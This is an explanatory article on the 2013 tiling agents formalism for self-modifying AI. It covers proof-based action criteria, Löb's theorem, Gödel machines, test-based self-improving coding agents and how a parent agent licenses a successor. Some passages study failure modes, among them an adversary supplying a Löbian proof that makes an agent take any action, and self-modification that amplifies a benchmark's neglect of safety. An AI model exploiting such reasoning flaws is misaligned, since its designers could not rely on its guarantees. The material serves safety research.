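# The 2013 tiling agents formalism of action criteria, goals and successor licensing

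## The question the formalism was built to answer, and the logic it uses

The tiling agents formalism is a mathematical model of an agent that can build other agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set it out in the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and Herreshoff worked at Google. They asked what an agent that can build another agent, or rewrite its own program, must know about the result before doing so.

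A parent is an agent that builds another agent, its successor. The parent has a goal, and building a capable successor with the same goal might be a good way to reach it. The parent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because a successor worth building will find plans that the parent has not found. But it can examine the rule by which the successor chooses its actions. In the 2013 model, an agent takes an action only when it has proved a particular theorem about it, roughly that the action either achieves the goal or leaves things harmlessly as they were. So the parent has to decide whether it can rely on proofs it has never seen, which is a question in mathematical logic.

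Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat self-modification as a special case of building a successor. An agent that rewrites itself has in effect built a successor that shares most of its code, handed over its hardware and stopped running. The advantage of this view is that one rule covers both cases, so an agent needs the same kind of proof whether it edits a line of its own program or builds a separate machine. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a later research proposal on the same problem, Abram Demski takes the opposite approach, defining the problem for a "predecessor" and a "successor" and then remarking that people usually picture the two as one agent at different times.

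The framing also avoids the question of what counts as self-modification, which readers of the first draft argued about. A calculator changes its memory at every keystroke, and an agent that learns a fact is no longer quite the same agent. The model doesn't need to draw a line, because it treats whatever acts after the change as the successor.

### Where the paper came from and what it was for

Yudkowsky had raised the problem in a 2011 talk on open problems in "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. From 11 to 18 November 2012, he and Herreshoff worked on it with Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Mihály Bárász of Google. MIRI (2013) later counted this meeting as its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection. But the week's main product was a definition of truth that uses probabilities. In March 2013, MIRI suggested that a similar approach might get around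 Löb's theorem, the result about provability that the paper's title refers to, but said nobody had explored this yet.

The second workshop ran from 3 to 24 April 2013, with eight more participants until the 11th. One participant, Benya Fallenstein, had a technique for getting past the difficulty, parametric polymorphism. The group improved it, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, and it became one of the constructions in the paper. An early draft of about 20,000 words came out in June. Yudkowsky announced it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), where he warned that nobody had reviewed the draft and asked readers to report mathematical errors. That summer, in MIRI's newsletter, *Greetings from the Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) told donors that the draft explained "one of the key open problems" on the institute's agenda. A revised draft is dated 7 October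 2013.

The authors did not offer the model as a design for a real AI. In his announcement, Yudkowsky called its content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and defended it with a comparison to chess. A program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power is very different from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But he argued that someone who can't write even that program is confused about the rules of chess or about what playing it involves, and has no hope of building the limited machine. Yudkowsky thought stable self-modification might be similar, but said he could not be certain.

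He also did not think the difficulty would stop anyone from building AI. In the comments under the announcement, he wrote that anyone who manages to build a Friendly AI was by default not troubled by it, and that people who can build AI will perhaps resolve it as a side effect of other work. He valued having a problem precise enough that people can see whether a proposed solution works.

Engineers mostly rely on testing, but Yudkowsky argues for proof because the risk from each rewrite accumulates. If every rewrite has an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, say by garbling the code that represents the goal, the chance of getting through 100 rewrites intact is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Testing on sample problems leaves some risk of this kind at every step. A proof's conclusion is true if its axioms are true, so the thousandth proof from the same axioms is as safe as the first. The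 remaining risk is that the axioms are false or that the mathematics doesn't match the machine. Yudkowsky thought the match could be close in the early stages, when the rewrites change a program on a highly deterministic chip, but he didn't expect a close match for most of the world outside the chip. He chose first-order logic (the standard logic of "not", "if", "every" and "some") because it has well-developed tools for reasoning about proofs.

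One commenter found the choice of model arbitrary. A self-improving AI might just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring weights, and if there are something like ten billion equally likely models, work on any one of them will almost surely be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested to read a paper about an economy that builds another economy whose prices all still derive from the same intrinsic goods. He argued that a definite attempt lets people say exactly what it can't do. For example, the mathematical definition of AIXI, an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, had helped him state his objections to it far more formally. His own model already had a known failure of this sort, because it relies on proofs, which stay valid when new facts arrive, while a probability can go down.

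That is a fair answer to the charge that a wrong model teaches nothing. It is a weaker answer to the commenter's other point, that the same people might have reduced the risk from AI more by doing something else, and the mathematics could not settle that.

### Theories, proofs and code numbers

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms in that language and some rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In PA a prime mark means "the next number", so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2. Two of its axioms govern addition:

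- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′

A proof is a finite list of lines, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Leaving out some routine logical steps, here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, from the second axiom with 0′ for x and 0 for y.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, from the first axiom.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, from line 1, after replacing 0′ + 0 with 0′ as line 2 permits.

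A simple program can check such a list. Logicians write PA ⊢ φ when PA has a proof of the sentence φ, so PA ⊢ 0′ + 0′ = 0″.

PA's language has no words for sentences or proofs, only for numbers. Kurt Gödel got around this in 1931 by giving every sentence a code number. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through, each symbol first receives a number of its own: 1 for "0", 2 for the prime mark, 5 for "=". The sentence 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers then serve as exponents on the successive primes 2, 3 and 5:

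2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 2430.

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so decoding is just as mechanical. The number 18 is 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup>, which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. The false sentence 0 = 0′ has the code 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> × 7<sup>2</sup> = 119,070. A proof is a list of sentences, so it also has a code, usually an enormous one. Corner quotes around an expression denote its code, so ⌜0 = 0⌝ is 2430.

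The relation "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" holds between two numbers, and a formula of arithmetic can express it. Adding "there is an x such that" in front gives a formula meaning that the sentence with code y is provable, which is abbreviated with a box, □. For example, □⌜0 = 0⌝ is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of 0 = 0, whose code is 2430.

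A program can always decide whether a given number x codes a proof of y, but no program can decide in general whether such an x exists. A search through 0, 1, 2 and so on stops if there is a proof and otherwise runs forever.

### Proving a sentence and proving that it is provable

PA ⊢ 0 = 0 means that some proof in PA ends with the line 0 = 0. PA ⊢ □⌜0 = 0⌝ means that another, much longer proof in PA ends with the line "some number codes a proof of sentence 2430", where 2430 is the number assigned to 0 = 0. Most of the difficulties in the tiling agents paper come from this difference between proving a sentence and proving that a proof of it exists.

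Going from the first to the second is always possible. Anyone who has a proof of φ can compute its code number, and PA can verify by plain calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. This is the first of three conditions on provability that the logician Martin Löb stated, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists for PA:

- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □⌜φ⌝.
- PA ⊢ □⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (□⌜φ⌝ → □⌜ψ⌝). If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half, and PA can prove as much.
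- PA ⊢ □⌜φ⌝ → □⌜□⌜φ⌝⌝. This is the first condition again, now as a theorem inside PA.

The list does not include the reverse direction, □⌜φ⌝ → φ, which means that if φ is provable, then φ. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and PA is sound, as the encyclopedia entry assumes. The theory's soundness schema is the collection of sentences □⌜φ⌝ → φ, one for each φ. Some of these sentences are easy theorems. PA proves "if 1 + 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 2" because it proves 1 + 1 = 2.

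Now take the false sentence 0 = 0′, and suppose that PA could prove □⌜0 = 0′⌝ → 0 = 0′. PA also proves that 0 is not equal to 0′, so it would prove that 0 = 0′ is not provable. That would amount to proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory, one that proves both a sentence and its negation, proves every sentence, including 0 = 0′. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it, no consistent theory with a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So PA cannot prove this instance of its soundness schema, though the instance is true. Löb's theorem extends this result to every φ that PA does not already prove.

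PA cannot prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 0′, and the LessWrong wiki entry *Standard provability predicate* traces this gap to nonstandard numbers. PA's axioms hold of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in structures that contain further elements beyond all of these. In some of those structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 0′", although it codes no actual proof. PA can prove only what holds in every structure that fits its axioms, including these.

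Consistency is a much weaker property than soundness. Suppose we add the axiom □⌜0 = 0′⌝, "PA proves that 0 = 1", to PA. The new theory is consistent, since a contradiction in it would give PA a proof of its own consistency. But the new axiom is false, because PA does not prove that 0 = 1. An agent that acts on proofs in this theory could therefore act on a falsehood without ever contradicting itself.

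### "If b then G", and the notation

In the 2013 model, agents must prove theorems built around conditionals, the simplest of which is "if b then G". Here b is the sentence that the agent takes a certain action, and G is the sentence that the outcome satisfies the goal. The "if" is the material conditional, written →. The sentence b → G is false only when b is true and G is false, and true otherwise. So "if 0 = 1, then 2 + 2 = 5" is a true sentence of arithmetic, and PA proves it.

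The arrow means less than "if" does in ordinary speech, since b → G can be true even when b does not bring G about or have anything to do with it. If the agent never takes the action, b → G is true whatever G is, so a proof that the action will not happen is also a proof that if it happens, the goal is achieved.

The notation distinguishes what a theory proves from what an agent has concluded. PA ⊢ φ means that a proof of φ exists in PA, whether or not anyone has found it, while ⊩ means that an agent has actually reached the conclusion. Unlike ⊢ and ⊩, the box (□) can appear inside sentences of the formal language, so one agent can use it to reason about what another can prove.

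| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A1, A0 | The parent and the successor it builds; the numbers run downward, so A2 builds A1 |
| Axm0 | The axioms of agent A0 |
| T ⊢ φ | The theory T has a proof of the sentence φ |
| A ⊩ φ | Agent A has concluded φ |
| ⌜φ⌝ | The code number of φ |
| □0⌜φ⌝ | A proof of φ from the axioms of A0 exists |
| G | The outcome satisfies the goal |
| ∅ | The fallback: the goal is not achieved, and nothing important is disturbed |
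| b → G | Material conditional: false only if the agent takes action b and G fails |
| ¬φ, φ ∨ ψ | Not φ; φ or ψ or both |

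## An agent that acts alone and only on proof

The simplest agent in the 2013 paper is A0, which builds nothing. It has no successor to trust, so the rule it acts by is easier to see on its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write the rule like this:

b̄ ⇒ A0 ⊩ (b̄ → G)

Here b is one of the actions open to A0, such as writing a number into memory. The bar turns the action into a sentence, so b̄ means "A0 takes action b". The plain b in b → G was shorthand for this sentence. The double arrow means "only if", and A0 ⊩ means "A0 has concluded that". The whole line means that A0 takes action b only if A0 has concluded that the outcome satisfies the goal if A0 takes action b.

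The single arrow is part of A0's formal language, while the double arrow is part of our description of A0 from outside. An agent that reasons about A0 must express the whole rule in its own language, replacing ⊩ with the provability box: b̄ → □0⌜b̄ → G⌝. This version is slightly weaker, because a proof can exist that A0 has not found.

The criterion allows A0 to take an action only if it has proved that the action achieves the goal. It doesn't require A0 to act whenever it has such a proof, so an agent that does nothing also satisfies it. Anyone who wants A0 to be useful has to add something, such as a procedure that searches through proofs in order of length and takes the first action for which it finds a proof of b̄ → G. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats the proof requirement as the defining feature of the 2013 agents, which must prove that their actions "achieve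 some criteria".

### A world with nothing left to find out

Proofs about outcomes are possible here because A0's modeled world is very simple. The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and closed, so nothing enters from outside. A0 knows it completely, because the axioms Axm0 are all true and describe the starting state and the effect of every action. A0 has no sensors and doesn't need any, since it could in principle deduce anything it might observe. It can be ignorant only of consequences it hasn't worked out from what it knows.

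The goal G is a yes-or-no condition on the outcome. A0 doesn't prefer one way of satisfying G to another, and it doesn't weigh a likely success against an unlikely one.

Suppose A0 can write to two memory registers that both hold 0. The goal is for the two numbers to have a sum of 8 and a product of 12. Success pays $20, leaving the registers untouched pays nothing, and any other result costs $1000.

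| Final contents | Sum | Product | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 12 | $20 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 15 | −$1000 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | −$1000 |
| 0 and 0, untouched | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Let b be the action of writing 2 and 6. A0 can reason as follows:

1. If A0 takes action b, the registers end up holding 2 and 6. This comes from the axioms about the machine.
2. 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. This is arithmetic.
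3. So if A0 takes action b, the sum is 8 and the product is 12, which is b̄ → G.

The criterion now permits b. It also permits writing 6 and 2, and it doesn't rank one order above the other. No other pair works, because two numbers with sum 8 and product 12 must be the roots of x² − 8x + 12 = 0, which are 2 and 6.

Let c be the action of writing 3 and 5, and suppose A0 took it. By the criterion, A0 must have concluded c̄ → G. A0's axioms are true and its rules of inference preserve truth, so c̄ → G is true. Since A0 took c, G is also true. But 3 × 5 is 15, so G is false. Therefore A0 never writes 3 and 5. The same argument applies to every other wrong pair, so A0 ends up with either $20 or nothing.

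The yes-or-no goal G alone does not explain this caution. An agent that cared only about G would lose nothing by guessing, because a failed guess and an untouched register both fail G. The reason for the rule is the $1000 loss, which is not part of G. The rule keeps A0 at its harmless fallback, ∅, until it has a proof.

The rule is also stricter than the payoffs alone justify. A guess that is right with probability p earns 20p − 1000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive once p exceeds about 98%. At 99% the average gain is $9.80. An agent that maximized expected payoff would take that gamble, but A0 would leave the registers alone.

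### When "if" has nothing to do with causes

The argument about 3 and 5 did not depend on actions causing their outcomes. The 2013 criterion uses logical implication in place of causal consequence, and an action can logically imply an outcome without causing it.

Suppose a timer will write 2 and 6 into the registers whatever A0 does, and A0 can blink a light. Since the goal will be achieved anyway, A0 can prove "if I blink the light, the goal is achieved", so the criterion permits blinking. Or suppose A0 controls only the left register, an exact copy of A0 controls the right one, and the goal is a sum of 8 and a product of 16. If A0 writes 4, so does the copy, so A0 may be able to prove that writing 4 achieves the goal. The implication holds even though A0's write does not cause the copy's write.

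Neither case does any harm, because the criterion has to ensure that G holds whenever A0 acts, and a true implication is enough for that, whatever makes it true. The missing causal link would matter more if the criterion were meant to explain why one action is worth taking and another is not.

A stranger case arises when A0 can prove that it will not take an action. A material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false, so a proof that A0 will never write 3 and 5 is enough for the criterion to permit writing them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raise this problem of vacuous proofs in a footnote.

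As long as the axioms are true, A0 can never use the permission, because if it wrote 3 and 5 after proving that it wouldn't, it would have proved a falsehood. But if a false axiom let A0 prove that it will not take some action, the criterion would no longer prevent A0 from taking it.

A0 also has trouble proving that it will not write 3 and 5 by reasoning about its own caution. It can prove that writing them would make G false, and that it would write them only after proving that doing so makes G true. If it did write them, these two proofs would together yield a proof that it does not, while a record of the program's run would yield a proof that it does, so its axioms would be inconsistent. A0 can therefore prove "if my axioms are consistent, I will not write 3 and 5". But by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't reach the unconditional conclusion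 this way. It might still prove it another way, for example if its program contains no instruction for writing a 3.

Vacuous proofs do more damage to agents that compare their options. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses the "five-and-ten problem", in which an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent looks for a proof of how much each choice would earn, then takes the choice with the larger proven amount. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

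If the agent found a proof of P, it would compare 5 with 0 and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the agent got 5, and the second half because it never took the $10. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this because it knows its own program. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves that a proof of P would imply P also proves P, so the agent can prove P. If it finds this proof before any other, it takes the $5.

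P is true, and the agent can go wrong even if its axioms are sound. Its mistake is to treat "if I take the 10, I get 0" as information about what the 10 is worth. According to *Embedded Agency*, adding uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can make the same argument about the case in which it does. A0 avoids this problem because it doesn't rank actions. It needs only one action that achieves G, and a true but misleading statement about another action can't make a bad action good.

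An agent that takes any action it has proved it will take is even worse off. Casper (2020) considers such an agent in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. The agent knows that if "I will do a" is provable, it will do a. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that it will do a, whatever a is, and so it does a. An adversary could supply the proof. A0's criterion excludes this design because it requires a proof that the action achieves the goal, which is different from a proof that the agent will take it.

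The remedy that Casper describes is to build the agent so that it would defy a proof about its own action. This disposition blocks such a proof, so the agent never has to defy one. A similar clause would work for A0: "on proving that I will not take action b, take action b". Taking b would still meet the criterion, since a proof that A0 will not take b already yields b̄ → G. If the axioms are true, the clause never triggers, because A0 would then take b and make the theorem it had proved false.

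### Acting more than once

In the register example, A0 writes both numbers in a single action. Suppose instead that it must write them one at a time. G concerns the final outcome, so A0 can write the 2 only if it proves "if I write 2 in the left register, the registers will end up with a sum of 8 and a product of 12". Whether that is true depends on what A0 does next. If it writes the 2 and then stops, the registers hold 2 and 0 and the loss is $1000, even though doing nothing was safe before the first write.

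A0 can't predict its next step from the criterion alone, because the criterion allows both writing the 6 and doing nothing. A0 therefore has to look at the rest of its own program. If the program is a fixed script, "write 2, then write 6", A0 can trace it and prove what the result will be. This is easy with two registers, but a long-lived agent would have to work out every later action before taking its first.

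Even without knowing which action it will take later, A0 could reason that any later action d will come with a proof that d achieves the goal. But to conclude that d does achieve the goal, it must infer d̄ → G from the existence of a proof of d̄ → G. That inference is an instance of its own soundness schema, which it can't prove in general. Even with that step, A0 would still have to show that it will take some later action and not stop halfway.

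An agent that acts repeatedly, without planning everything in advance, already has roughly the same relationship to its later self as a parent has to a successor. It has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet.

### The Gödel machine

Ten years before the tiling paper, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines* a program that changes itself only on proof. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving method, such as a standard learning algorithm, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The searcher produces pairs of a candidate program and a proof. When it finds a proof that switching to the candidate at a certain time gives higher utility than carrying on, and enough time is left to switch, the machine hands control to the candidate. The candidate may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

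Utility here is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the resources that computation uses and whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be random. The machine also receives inputs, and a special instruction turns the current contents of its memory into theorems. In these respects it is much less idealized than A0.

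A0 needs a proof for every action, while the Gödel machine needs one only to rewrite itself. Before its first rewrite, its ordinary actions come from an initial method that nobody has proved to be any good. To rewrite itself, Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that switching is better than not switching, rather than that the goal will be achieved, as A0 must. It can do this without calculating either utility. For instance, it may be able to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher will save more time than the change takes to install, whatever the exact utilities are. A relaxed version of the rule accepts any rewrite that provably makes things no worse.

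Schmidhuber compares two options without using two "if" sentences of the A0 kind, which can lead to the five-and-ten problem. A single bit in the machine's memory controls the switch, and the required theorem compares the utility of the machine's state with that bit replaced by 1 to the utility of the same state with it replaced by 0. A proof that the bit will in fact stay 0 does not by itself settle what would follow if it were 1, so this comparison is closer to the ordinary idea of consequence than a material conditional is.

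Schmidhuber proves that each such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that switching now is better than continuing to search, even counting any better rewrite that the machine might find later. If waiting were the better choice, the machine could not prove that switching now is better. Schmidhuber's stated assumption is that the axioms are consistent, but the result also requires them to be true, as does the safety of both this machine and A0. A consistent set of axioms can describe an environment that doesn't exist, and a machine that reasons from it could prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement.

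Schmidhuber also argues that a proof in favor of a rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from it, because their effects are part of the utility being compared. This holds whenever such a proof exists. But if the new program will also rewrite itself based on proofs, the machine must reason in advance about changes the new program will find, which is the difficulty A0 met between its two writes. The theorem doesn't show that the machine can find such proofs. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and adds that humans can't do much without a proof of usefulness either.

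### Tests in place of proofs

People often improve programs without proving anything, and when researchers built working systems on Schmidhuber's idea, they gave up the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the underlying language model was trained.

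Their system is a program that uses a language model to write code. It edits its own code but leaves the model unchanged. It begins with one agent. In each round it picks an agent from an archive and has it study the logs of its own test results, propose a new feature and build that feature into its own code. The system then tests the new version on coding tasks. After 80 rounds the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents modify existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Some of the gains came from better editing tools, and some from making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

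A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't score higher than its parent. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's before rising again, so requiring improvement at every step would have ended that lineage. The system could not edit the search procedure. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable too.

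The method assumes that agents that do better on coding tests are also better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that this link is weak. In the Darwin system's runs on 60 SWE-bench tasks, an agent's score had a correlation of only about 0.29 with the best result among its descendants, with agents weighted by the number of tests taken. They therefore rate an agent by the share of tests that it and all its descendants have passed. This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 in their own system's runs.

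Starting from the same 40% agent and with 800 test evaluations, the new system solved 34 of those 60 tasks (56.7%) and the Darwin system solved 32 (53.3%), a difference too small to mean much. The reduction in computing time is more impressive, from 1,231 CPU-hours to 517, though part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked are solvable, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. With a stronger language model, GPT-5, the resulting agent solved 57.3% of a related set, SWE-bench Lite. The best officially checked human-designed agent scored 56.7% with a different model.

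Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew the true long-run value of each agent's line of descendants. The theorem assumes that proofs use none of the budget, that each modification uses exactly one unit of it and that only the final agent's score counts. The working system only estimates that value from test results, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular modification is an improvement.

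The theorem also assumes that trials are repeatable, with the test environment reset each time. Repeatability is a large part of why testing works for these systems. Both teams run their agents in isolated environments, where a bad version wastes some computing time and the search can go back to an earlier one. Schmidhuber's original machine runs only once, without resets, and A0 can't undo what it has written in the registers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the omission worse over the generations. A0 has a similar problem, since it can prove that an action satisfies G but can't check that G is what its designers wanted.

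## A parent that licenses a successor with weaker axioms

Suppose that A0 has a parent, A1. A1 has the same goal G and could write to the registers itself, but it can also build A0 and leave the writing to A0. Building A0 is one of A1's possible actions, so A1 must first prove the theorem that its own action criterion requires for that action. A parent licenses a successor when it proves the theorem required for building it.

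The theory of the parent, A1, proves all of A0's axioms and also proves that whatever follows from them is true. Standard set theory has this relation to PA because it can define the set of natural numbers, prove that PA's axioms hold there and conclude that everything PA proves about them is true. The parent needs the extra strength because no consistent theory of the ordinary kind can prove the same thing about itself.

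### From A0's rule to A1's conclusion

The derivation needs a little more notation. ∀b means "for every action b open to A0", ∃b means "for some action b open to A0", and Ā0 is the sentence "A1 builds A0". A1 supposes that it builds A0 and then leaves the registers alone, and it reasons as follows:

1. ∀b: b̄ → □0⌜b̄ → G⌝. If A0 takes an action, then A0's axioms prove that the action achieves the goal. A1 learns this by inspecting A0's program.
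2. □0⌜φ⌝ → φ, for every sentence φ. If A0's axioms prove a sentence, the sentence is true. This is A0's soundness schema, which A1's stronger theory supplies.
3. ∀b: □0⌜b̄ → G⌝ → (b̄ → G). If A0's axioms prove that an action achieves the goal, then it does. This applies line 2 to the sentences that A0 acts on.
4. ∀b: b̄ → G. Any action that A0 takes achieves the goal.
5. ¬(∃b: b̄) → ∅. If A0 never acts, the result is the fallback, with the registers untouched.
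6. Ā0 → (∅ ∨ G). If A1 builds A0, the outcome is either the fallback or the goal, because A0 either acts at some point or never does.

Line 4 follows from lines 1 and 3. Suppose A0 takes action b. Then a proof of b̄ → G exists by line 1, so b̄ → G is true by line 3. Since A0 takes b, G is also true.

The step from line 2 to line 3 combines a list of separate sentences into one sentence about every action. If each register holds a digit from 0 to 9, there are 100 ways to fill the pair, and A1 can combine 100 instances of the schema. If the numbers have no upper limit, A1 needs the slightly stronger principle that, for every number n, if A0's axioms prove that n has a certain property, then n has it. Set theory also proves this principle about PA, so a parent as strong as set theory can take this step.

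A1's trust also depends on which axioms A0 has. Suppose a variant of A0 has one false axiom, that the right register stores double whatever the agent writes there. This variant can prove that writing 2 and 3 will leave 2 and 6 in the registers, so its rule permits an action that would really leave 2 and 3 and cost $1000. A1 can't accept line 2 for this variant, because the variant trivially proves its own false axiom, and A1 would have to believe that axiom despite being able to refute it. If A0 merely lacks some of A1's axioms, it proves less and acts less often, but A1 can still trust what it does prove.

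### Why A1 can't promise success

If A1 followed A0's criterion, it would need to prove a stronger theorem, Ā0 → G, with no fallback. To do that, A1 would have to know that A0 will act, but it has learned from A0's program only what must be true if A0 acts. A0 might run out of time before it finds a proof, and its criterion allows it to do nothing even after finding one.

The register problem is too easy to show the difficulty clearly. A harder goal would be to write two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is a particular 600-digit number. Fast tests can prove that the number has such factors without finding them, so A1 can know that a right answer exists. It can also know that A0 would eventually find an answer by trying every possible factor, though that could take around 10<sup>300</sup> divisions. But if the payment depends on what the registers hold at midnight, A1 has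 to know that A0 will finish by then. If A0 uses a clever factoring method, the only practical way to find out may be to run it.

A1 therefore needs a criterion that it can meet without this knowledge:

b̄ ⇒ A1 ⊩ (b̄ → (∅ ∨ G))

Here b is one of A1's own actions, such as building A0. A1 may act only if it has concluded that the action leads to the fallback or the goal. This rule is looser than A0's. An action that provably achieves G also provably achieves "∅ or G", so A1's rule permits everything that A0's rule would permit an agent with the same knowledge. It also permits actions that A1 knows will accomplish nothing. A1 therefore differs from A0 in its rule as well as its extra axioms, and it holds its successor to a stricter standard than its own.

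The looser rule doesn't expose A1 to the $1000 loss, because that outcome is neither the fallback nor the goal. As long as A1's axioms are true, building A0 earns either $20 or $0, though A1 doesn't know which.

A1 can just as easily license a successor that never does anything. Suppose A0's program is an endless loop with no instruction that writes to a register. Then the statement that A0 acts only on proof is true because A0 takes no actions, and the fallback follows immediately. A1 may build this agent, one that gives up after a millisecond, or one whose axioms are too weak to prove anything about the registers.

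| Possible successor | Can A1 prove "∅ or G"? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A0, which acts only on proof | Yes, by the derivation | $20 or $0 |
| A script that writes 2 and 6 | Yes, by tracing the script | $20 |
| An endless loop that writes nothing | Yes | $0 |
| A program that writes 2 and the last digit of a long calculation | Only if A1 does the calculation and the digit is 6 | $20 or −$1000 |

The guarantee does not extend from safety to success, because A1's criterion, like A0's, only permits actions and never requires A1 to pick a useful successor. A designer has to add something that makes A1 prefer A0 to the endless loop.

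That addition could use tests instead of proofs. A1 could run several licensed designs on practice problems in isolation and build the fastest, much as Zhang and colleagues select coding agents by their test scores. A bad choice among licensed successors would cost A1 at most the $20 it could have earned. Separating the two questions helps because tests can compare speeds reasonably well but are poor at ruling out a rare disaster.

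### What the fallback assumes

With two memory registers, obviously nothing bad happens if A0 never acts. But the fallback ∅ combines the claim that this is the outcome when no agent acts with the claim that this outcome is harmless, and one can be true without the other.

Suppose A0 controls the cooling pumps of a nuclear reactor, and the core overheats while A0 is still looking for a proof. If ∅ only means that no agent acted, a meltdown counts as the fallback, and A1's criterion permits it. If ∅ means that nothing important is disturbed, line 5 of the derivation is false, and A1 can't license A0. The designers would have to find another safe default, such as a reactor that shuts itself down when it gets no instructions, and in settings like this most of the safety comes from whoever built the default.

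Even when A0 takes no official action, it occupies memory, uses electricity and warms the room while it searches for proofs. If ∅ required that nothing change, A1 could never build anything. The definition of ∅ therefore has to ignore the heat but count overwriting somebody else's files during the search as a disturbance. Someone must decide which side effects matter and state that decision in A1's language. A1 can't check whether the decision is right, just as A0 couldn't check that G was what its designers wanted.

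A1's looser criterion depends on the definition of ∅, so a mistake in ∅ can do as much harm as a mistake in G. Suppose the designers define the fallback ∅ as "the right register still holds 0". The untouched registers fit this description, but so do registers that hold 2 and 0, which cost $1000. A1 could then prove that a script that writes a single 2 and stops leads to "∅ or G", so its criterion would let it build that script. A0 would never write a single 2 and stop, because its rule doesn't mention the fallback.

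The model also treats building a useless agent as harmless. That is reasonable if A1 can try again afterward. But if the useless agent uses up the only spare processor, A1 loses its chance to achieve the goal, and its criterion gives it no reason to avoid this.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A1 reached its conclusion without finding out what A0 will write. This meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which requires that a parent be able to trust its successor without predicting the successor's particular actions. They named the principle after Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer, who had remarked on how hard it is for authors to write characters smarter than themselves.

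Their example is Deep Blue, whose programmers played chess far worse than the machine they built. If they had been able to predict each of its moves, they could have played just as well themselves. To get a program that played better than they did, they had to give up knowing exactly what it would play. But they could still know that it was looking for moves that lead to a win, because they had written the search.

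Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later applied the argument to self-improving agents in general, in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They argue that an agent that could predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as those successors.

One objection, in the Arbital article *Vinge's Principle*, is that a person could in theory predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all of its calculations on paper. That is true, but the person would have to do all of Deep Blue's work to predict a move this way. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than 500 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations.

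A1 could do the same to A0, since with enough time it could trace A0's program to the end. The logic allows this. The modelers impose the Vingean principle as an extra condition, because a method of trust that works only for predictable successors wouldn't help with the successors worth building.

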